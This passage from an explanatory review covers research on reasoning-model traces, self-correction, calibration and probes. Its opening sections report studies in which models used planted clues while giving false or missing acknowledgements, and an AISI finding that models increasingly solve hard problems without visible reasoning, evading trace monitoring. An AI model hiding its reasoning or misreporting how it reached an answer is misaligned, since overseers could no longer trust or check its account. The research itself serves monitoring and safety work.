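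In 21,272 attempts with clues of this kind, METR found only three where the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor written out the steps for working it out. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. Under METR's standard, a model would pass if it wrote that it had seen "8 × 2" in a dream and then did the calculation the clue called for, because a reader could follow the calculation even though its stated source was false. By Anthropic's standard, traces were unreliable even for complex clues.

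OpenAI's o3 could usually tell from a model's trace whether it had used a clue, even when the model's acknowledgement was false or missing. METR showed o3 the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those where it hadn't. It did about as well when the clue was trivial, perhaps because the right answer to a very hard problem looks odd without supporting work. METR had to write an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, and this may have made them more open about using them.

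How much a trace reveals thus depends on how hard the task is for the model. If the model can recall the answer, the trace may contribute little to it and may leave out what did produce it, but if the model has to work the answer out in writing, changing the steps can change the answer. Most real questions probably fall between these cases, with some steps affecting the answer and much of the text having no effect.

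In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found in November that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A newer model might therefore not need to write anything to use a clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use only by writing out its steps.

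For the cases in between, researchers still need an experiment that changes the internal signal and the text separately. They could take one model and a set of problems graded by how often it solves them without written reasoning. Partway through a trace, when a probe indicates answer B, they would overwrite the signal so that it pointed to C and leave the text alone. In another run, they would change a step in the text so that it led to C and hold the signal at B. A final answer that matched the signal would mean the answer was in effect already settled when the researchers intervened, while one that matched the text would mean it still depended on the writing. The results would be informative only if overwriting the signal just before the model answers reliably changed the answer. Han and colleagues' method failed this check.

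## Does checking its own work catch a model's errors?

If reasoning models monitor themselves, as the second account holds, they should be able to find and fix their own mistakes without outside information, which researchers call self-correction. A useful check has to catch wrong answers and leave right ones alone. When a model is usually right, a check that wrongly rejects even a small share of its right answers can introduce more errors than it fixes.

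### Early failures and later training

In 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, asking a model to review its answer often made the answer worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. In another condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

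| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

If an answer key is used to stop the model once its answer is right, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, being asked to try again also reveals that its last choice was wrong. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems without the key, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They concluded that the models they tested could not judge their own reasoning, and noted that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on answer keys.

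These results are now out of date, because developers have since trained models to check their work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems on its first attempt. When they told it that there might be an error and asked for a new solution, it solved 41.4%. The second attempt corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

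Fine-tuning the model on cases where a second attempt had fixed the first did not help. The model then changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 19.6% of the problems, presumably because the training data had no examples of leaving a correct answer alone. When examples in which both attempts were right were added, the model rarely changed its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same result, since a model can earn the reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

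Kumar and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, they rewarded the model for better second attempts while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improving between them. After this training, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first, and the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.4% of the problems. This implies that it corrected a wrong answer on about 5.8%, not much more than the 4.6% before training, so it had mainly learned to leave right answers alone.

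In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, multiplied to get 24, and gave the correct answer, 3.

Mathematical proofs are harder to check, because there may be no final number to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. It tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They then taught the model to assess its proofs as the verifier would:

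1. Mathematicians scored a collection of proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. Reinforcement learning taught the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
3. A verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults, so another model checked that the faults were real.
4. The proof-writing model then produced proofs followed by its own assessments, and the verifier and the fault-checking model scored both.

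The reward was

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A model that writes a worthless proof scores 0.24 if it accurately lists the proof's faults and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A sound proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The model therefore gains something by admitting a fault, but much more by fixing it before finishing.

The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it could not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, but it used far more computation than an ordinary request. For each problem, it first wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 separate times, then went through up to 16 rounds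 of revision.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Most reasoning models have not been trained this way to assess their own work, but their traces still contain plenty of apparent checking. Models often write several more pages after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what those pages contribute. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another language model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. People who reviewed a sample judged 94% of the marks correct.

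Depending on the model, the text after the first such answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the passages between one stated answer and the next ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% of the passages changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also rechecked easy problems more than hard ones, although good monitoring would do the reverse.

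Yet models seem to learn more from traces that contain a lot of rechecking. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six copies of each trace, cut the first copy after the first stated answer, the second after the second, and so on, and had the original model write a final reply for each. They trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each set.

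The models trained on the longest traces beat those trained on the shortest by 4.05 points, although their training set contained only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. They also varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction from none to all, but a higher share did not make the models better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning similarly raised the first-answer accuracy of two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from text after the first answer grew by only 0.3 and 0.1.

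Kang and colleagues counted only what came after the first complete answer, so these numbers don't show that checking is nearly useless. If a model catches a wrong sign halfway through a derivation, its first answer improves, but they didn't count that as a correction.

The text a model writes after its first answer can improve accuracy. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut token use by 30%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. On average, continuing past the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors.

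### The same error in the user's words

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished between these causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3". In the other, the wrong answer was the beginning of the model's own response, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

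Tsui calls the shortfall a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models tested without a reasoning mode. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of users' errors would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

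Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, which makes for a close comparison:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Wait" added | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The percentages measure how often the model reached the right answer after an error in its own response. Every test item contained an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon correct work.

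In a 2026 revision, Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning collections contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples from one of these collections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. The model became better at correcting mathematical errors even though almost none of the examples were mathematical, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of correcting itself.

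Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the model's own response and when the same error was in the user's message. The average difference gave a direction in the models' activations. Shifting the activations along this direction, towards the state associated with a user's error, made the models correct themselves more often. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in a different way.

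Tsui had planted most of these errors. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made and missed by themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing errors to the user therefore helps models catch some of them, but the models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the others.

### Recovering from a corrupted trace

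Planted errors also show what a model does when it has to continue from faulty work. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, each with one equation changed. In one problem, a boy had 42 + 14 buttons, and the altered text gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. On a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the false figure a typo and recalculated.

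| Model | Right after a correct beginning | Right after one false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Each figure is based on 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be chance. Still, the small models clearly relied on the supplied work far more than the strongest ones did. Other kinds of errors had different effects. Changing the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 20 points, but some of those questions did not specify a unit for the answer.

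The models in that experiment were given solutions they had not written. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interfered with traces that nine reasoning models had written themselves. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, cut each trace at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and altered it there. The alterations included a false step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the beginning of reasoning about an unrelated subject. The model then continued each altered trace eight times.

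In most cases, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. After an invented rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original equation. After a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, it wrote that its own problem was about a two-digit number. Expressions of doubt became more common immediately after an alteration and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive false steps, with room to reason between steps.

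Models used extra tokens to recover. A false step lengthened the rest of the trace by 9% to 32% for most models, and irrelevant text often lengthened it by more than half. Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the whole trace up to that point, which added no errors but removed many of the expressions of doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident style and often stopped much sooner.

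In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started a model's trace with reasoning about a different question, a slightly altered version of the question, or a complete wrong solution, and let the model carry on. Accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. Yet when the researchers showed large models the irrelevant passages and asked whether they addressed the question, the models were almost always right. They could therefore recognise the problem when asked, which psychologists call monitoring, but often failed to act on it while reasoning, which psychologists call control.

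Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which a 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, the model continued with the wrong subject. In 29, it paused at least once to reconsider, but only to check details within that subject. Larger models recovered from these short passages less often than smaller ones. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and after full-length reasoning about an altered version of the question, but even then the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

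The two studies tested some of the same models, so a difference in ability can't explain the contrast. The more likely reason is whether correct work came before the corrupted text. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, at least the first tenth of the trace was usually the model's own correct work, which restated the problem and began to solve it. The inserted text didn't fit with that work, and the model could return to its earlier reasoning. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the trace contained only the misleading text, so continuing with it was consistent with everything the model appeared to have written.

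A result from von Recum and colleagues' logic problems supports this explanation. They tried adding "Wait" after each alteration. When the alteration was the beginning of unrelated reasoning, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that models mostly got right by 20.5 percentage points if the alteration came early in the trace, but by only 6.7 points if it came near the end. Models apparently needed the prompt most when they had written little reasoning of their own. The problems also differed, since von Recum and colleagues used only ones that every model could already solve.

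That selection limits what we can learn about natural errors from planted ones. A planted error interrupts a solution the model can complete, but a natural error often occurs because the model has misunderstood something, and the same misunderstanding can affect the check.

### How much a check improves reliability

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It then checks its answers, flagging 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

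| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 760 | 120 | 880 |

Of the 880 answers that pass, 760 are right, or about 86%. The check has raised reliability from 80% to 86%, and someone who sees "I have verified this result" still faces about a one-in-seven chance of an error. In general, if a is the share of answers that are right, h the share of wrong answers flagged and f the share of right answers flagged, then

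P(right | not flagged) = a(1 − f) ÷ [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h)].

An outside check does not rely on the model's own judgement. If one replaced the self-check and caught 99% of errors with the same false-alarm rate, only 2 wrong answers would pass alongside the 760 right ones. About 99.7% of the unflagged answers would then be right.

Having the model check itself repeatedly may not give the same result, because checks by the same model are not independent. If the 120 remaining errors got through because the model has learned something false, it may pass nearly all of them again. If the checks were independent, the second would catch 40% of the 120 errors, and 91% of the answers that passed both would be right. Ten independent checks would raise that figure to about 99.7%, although they would also reject about 40% of the right answers.

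### Why the solver and the checker make the same mistakes

If a model has learned incorrectly that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will probably repeat the error when it reviews its advice. Its errors in answering and in checking are correlated, so the check is least likely to flag the answers that most need correction. A model could be good at catching other people's errors and still miss many of its own.

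A model's errors in answering and in checking can be correlated because both steps use the same knowledge, or because the check follows text in which the model has already committed to an answer. Moving the check to a new conversation removes that text but not the gaps in the model's knowledge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used software tasks to measure the influence of the earlier text. Models wrote patches for faults in real programs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct, and the researchers tested which ones worked.

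The chance that a working patch would get a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch just after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In the last two cases, ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches. Changing how much the models could reason before rating made no consistent difference.

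This suggests that presenting the work in a new conversation, without the reasoning that produced it, is an easy way to improve checking. The benefit will vary, though. In Tsui's experiment with natural errors, the models still missed about nine in ten errors when the errors appeared in a user's message. A different model may help more if its training gave it different weaknesses, but models that learned from similar text can share misconceptions.

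Even when a model is told that its answer is wrong, its next answer may not be better. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions like the well-known one about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not copy a published test item. Only 59 of the first 256 questions met these rules. The researchers then told the models which questions had failed and asked them to explain why and try again.

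The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but in 97 of 120 cases the model repeated the same kind of fault. Reasoning models did no better than other models. The exact figures are uncertain because language models judged the questions and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Still, the results suggest that some of the improvement came from trying again rather than from understanding the fault.

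### Voting over several answers

If trying again sometimes works by chance, a developer can make use of this by having the model solve the problem several times and taking the most common final answer, without asking the model to judge any of them. Huang and colleagues also tested this with GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. When copies of the model debated the problem instead, accuracy was only 83.0% with nine responses in total.

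Voting works when wrong answers are scattered and right ones agree. A slip in arithmetic might produce 41 in one attempt and 47 in another, while the correct attempts all give 43. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Consider a yes-or-no question on which each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of nine attempts is right is

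P = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, with k running from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of nine. For p = 0.6 this gives 73%, but for p = 0.4 it gives 27%. Adding more attempts pushes these figures towards 100% and zero.

The wrong answer that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave about the Argentine salt flat is an example of the second case. A vote over many attempts would almost certainly have been wrong too, and the agreement between attempts would have looked like evidence that the answer was right. Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. A program can count matching numbers or multiple-choice options, but two essays or proofs rarely match word for word.

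### Running the program and checking the proof

Testing a program avoids the misunderstanding that a model's work and its own review can share, because the result depends on what the program does. If a function should return the median of a list and returns 5 for the list 1, 2, 9, the test fails however convincing the model's explanation is. Unlike rereading, a failed test also gives the model new information, such as the wrong output or the line where the program crashed, which it can use to repair the code.

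But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A median function that returns the middle item of the sorted list passes every test with an odd number of items, but fails on 1, 2, 3, 4, where the median is 2.5. A test can also reject a correct program, for instance one that lists the right results in a different order from the test's answer. If the model writes the tests itself, they can contain the same errors as the code. A model that has misread the specification may write wrong code that passes its own tests.

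Proof checkers cover every case. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. It applies the same rules however the proof was produced, even if a model found it after 10,000 failed attempts or wrote a trace full of nonsense beforehand.

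An early example is AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind that wrote its proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

A proof checker confirms that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people meant.

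Mistakes in translating a problem into a formal statement can be hard to see. The equation x² − 2y² = 0 has no solution in positive whole numbers, because a solution would make the square root of 2 a fraction. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns zero instead of a negative result. If someone writes the equation with natural numbers, Lean accepts x = 1 and y = 1 as a solution, because it evaluates 1 − 2 as 0. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions. For a famous conjecture, this is usually far less work than reading the proof, and many people can do it. For a question such as whether a contract is fair or which treatment a patient should have, there may be no formal statement to check.

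## Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

When users have no outside way to check an answer, they have to judge how far to trust it. A model could help by giving a reliable probability that its answer is right. This would help even if the model couldn't correct its errors, as long as it was less confident in them than in its right answers.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them will be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

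Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Both get the same seven right, but they state different levels of confidence.

| Questions | Answers | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | Wrong | 80% | 90% |
| 6 to 8 | Right | 60% | 99% |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 60% | 90% |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

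ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Model A gave 80% confidence to five answers, of which four were right, and 60% to five answers, of which three were right. Its confidence matched its accuracy in both groups, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Model B gave 99% to seven right answers and 90% to three wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277, which is very poor.

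The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(confidence if right > confidence if wrong) + ½ P(equal confidence)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (8 + 5) ÷ 21, or about 0.62. For model B, the right answer always has higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1.

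Model A is perfectly calibrated but discriminates badly. If a user accepts only the answers it gives with 80% confidence, one in five will be wrong. Model B is always right when its confidence is 99% and always wrong when it is 90%, so a user who knows this can decide which answers to accept without making mistakes. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.20 and model B 0.24.

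Discrimination also depends on how difficult the task is. When people judge which of two lights is brighter, a larger difference in brightness makes their answers more accurate and also makes it easier to tell a sound judgement from a guess. Better discrimination may therefore come from an easier task rather than better monitoring. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. The ordinary d′ measures how well someone tells the two lights apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The ratio

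M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

is 1 if confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. With a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, so some of that evidence has been lost. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on something the answer did not use, such as a realisation after responding. The method also separates discrimination from a general tendency to feel confident.

Liu and colleagues report that such measures usually show weak to moderate monitoring in language models. They add that the method is hard to apply to essays or open questions because it needs a small, fixed set of possible answers.

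### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. It compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because the published tables give identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3-32B, which looks like a copying error.

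Reasoning models usually solve more problems, and that alone could reduce overconfidence. Yoon and colleagues therefore included factual questions, where writing out steps helps little. On one set of these questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find out which part of a trace mattered, they edited the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and had the model state its confidence again. These are the results on trivia questions:

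| What the model could read | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No phrases such as "maybe" or "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The passage in which the model assessed its own confidence contributed little, while considering other answers contributed much more. Removing "maybe" and similar phrases made the model overconfident, though it still gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. These results suggest the model bases its stated confidence partly on its own text, much as a reader would be less sure of an answer after seeing plausible alternatives. This is a form of monitoring, but it doesn't require privileged access to the network's internal state.

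By contrast, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models often gave more than 85% confidence to wrong answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, o3-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on five sets of questions. More reasoning effort made the models more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

Mei and colleagues also had models read a finished trace and reassess the answer. In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra in 1961, but the correct year was 1969. When told to look for flaws in the trace, the model wrote that the date was based on guesses from Serra's biography and lowered its confidence to 20%. This second reading improved the calibration of o3-mini and R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

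*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* reports five experiments on 17 models. Larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and in some families the smallest models did this best. Long traces with little variation raised accuracy but made self-assessment worse. Small models trained on large models' traces acquired the same weakness.

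These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies compare different things. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models that also worked step by step but explored alternatives and backtracked much less, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more and less reasoning in the same models. A model may consider alternatives in the first few hundred tokens, then mostly add support for an answer it has already reached. This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that making models continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

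The studies use different measures, too. *Thinking Out Loud*, by Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, found that training on reasoning traces can improve calibration, while the trade-off study found that it harmed discrimination. The same model can show both effects. ECE also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0 on a test where it gets 90% right, and 0.5 on one where it gets 40% right.

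Results on wrong answers alone need careful interpretation. Suppose a model at low effort has low confidence in some of its wrong answers and high confidence in others. If extra effort corrects only the low-confidence ones, average confidence in the remaining errors will rise even though the model's confidence has not risen for any of them. This could explain part of the increase that Mei and colleagues found, but they also found greater overconfidence overall.

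### What the network's activity reveals

A model may have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence shows. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), studies consistently find that the probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does.

The probes discussed earlier predict which answer a model would give. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. They divided traces from six reasoning models into sections that each reached an answer, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark each answer right or wrong. The probes learned to predict these marks from the model's activations at the end of each section.

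When training and test problems came from the same collection, most probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and one exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. Their ECE was usually 0.10 or less. The information also appeared early. For one model, a probe reading the activations a tenth of the way through a section came within 14 percentage points of the best accuracy of 79%. A probe trained on the corresponding ordinary model did much worse, so training on long traces may have strengthened the signal.

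Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence score for an intermediate answer was high enough. This reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The model had evidently kept reasoning after reaching answers that its activations indicated were probably right.

The probes did not transfer equally well to every kind of problem. These results are for one 8-billion-parameter model:

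| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | The same | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | AIME | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Logic puzzles | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| School mathematics | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Logic puzzles | AIME | 0.81 | 0.31 |

On AIME, the probes still ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were far from the real accuracy. A developer would need new examples with known answers before relying on those probabilities. The probes learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so they may have found a pattern, such as signs of a hard problem, that the model does not use to judge its own work.

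### Monitoring without control

Even if a model's confidence is informative, the model may not act on it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently write more when they were less confident.

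Cao and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores were good enough to steer a model. They tested confidence before solving, confidence afterwards, and the two combined, requiring an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every requirement. Gemini 3 Flash ranked its answers well, with AUROCs of 0.82 before solving and 0.74 afterwards, but its ECE was about 0.5.

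They then built software that acted on Sonnet 4.6's confidence:

1. The model stated its confidence, solved the problem and stated its confidence again.
2. A rule fitted to 100 other problems used both numbers to decide whether to accept the answer.
3. If the rule rejected the answer, the model tried again. It could see its earlier answer and the reason for its doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have led it into the same mistake.
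4. If there were several attempts, another request to the model chose one of them without seeing any confidence scores.

On 1,859 difficult problems in science, programming and image-based reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost almost twice as much. The gain came from problems where the model had low or medium confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% when confidence was low, but fell from 67% to 64% when it was high.

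Some of this improvement may come from retrying alone. On a sample of 100 problems, the full system scored 47.0%, and a version that chose at random which problems to retry scored 45.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence also varied much less between attempts at the same problem than between problems, so it could help identify hard problems but not the best attempt at a given problem.

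Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested control by asking 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. A model that acts on accurate monitoring should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones, so Cacioli measured the difference

share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

| Model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
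| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 |
| Qwen 80B, ordinary version | +29.5 |
| Qwen 80B, reasoning version | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 |

The reasoning version of Qwen was more accurate than the ordinary version but kept nearly all its answers, right or wrong. R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers, even though it got everything right on four of the five sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash kept at least 95% of its answers. Cao and colleagues found that Gemini's confidence ranked answers well, so its failure to withdraw wrong ones looks more like a problem of control than of monitoring. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and Cacioli ran each test once.

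In another part of the test, models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as poor regulation. But a hint earns at most half credit, so answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A model that is right on most questions should therefore answer directly nearly every time.

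In the Delegate Game from *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen. The aim is to maximise the team's score, which gives the model a better reason to hold back when it is likely to be wrong. Most models delegated questions they had previously got wrong more often than questions they had got right. The correlation between choosing to answer and having been right never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Some models had useful information about their accuracy but delegated far too often or too rarely. Models could also have used surface clues, such as question length, so even this modest correlation may overstate their self-knowledge.

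Sometimes the trace itself contains a warning that the model doesn't act on. A model may write that a problem lacks a necessary number, then invent one and continue. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, used a separate fast model to watch for this. About every 256 tokens, the reasoning model pauses and the observer estimates the probability p that a statement about the trace is true, for instance that the model has noticed missing information but is still trying to produce a definite answer. Software adds up the evidence:

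S ← max{0, S + ln(p ÷ (1 − p))}

Probabilities above 50% raise S and those below 50% lower it. When S first rises above zero, the software resets it and inserts a reminder for the model to check whether it has everything it needs. If S then reaches a set threshold, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model decline to answer. With a threshold of 4, two estimates of 90% after the reminder are enough, because each adds about 2.2 to S.

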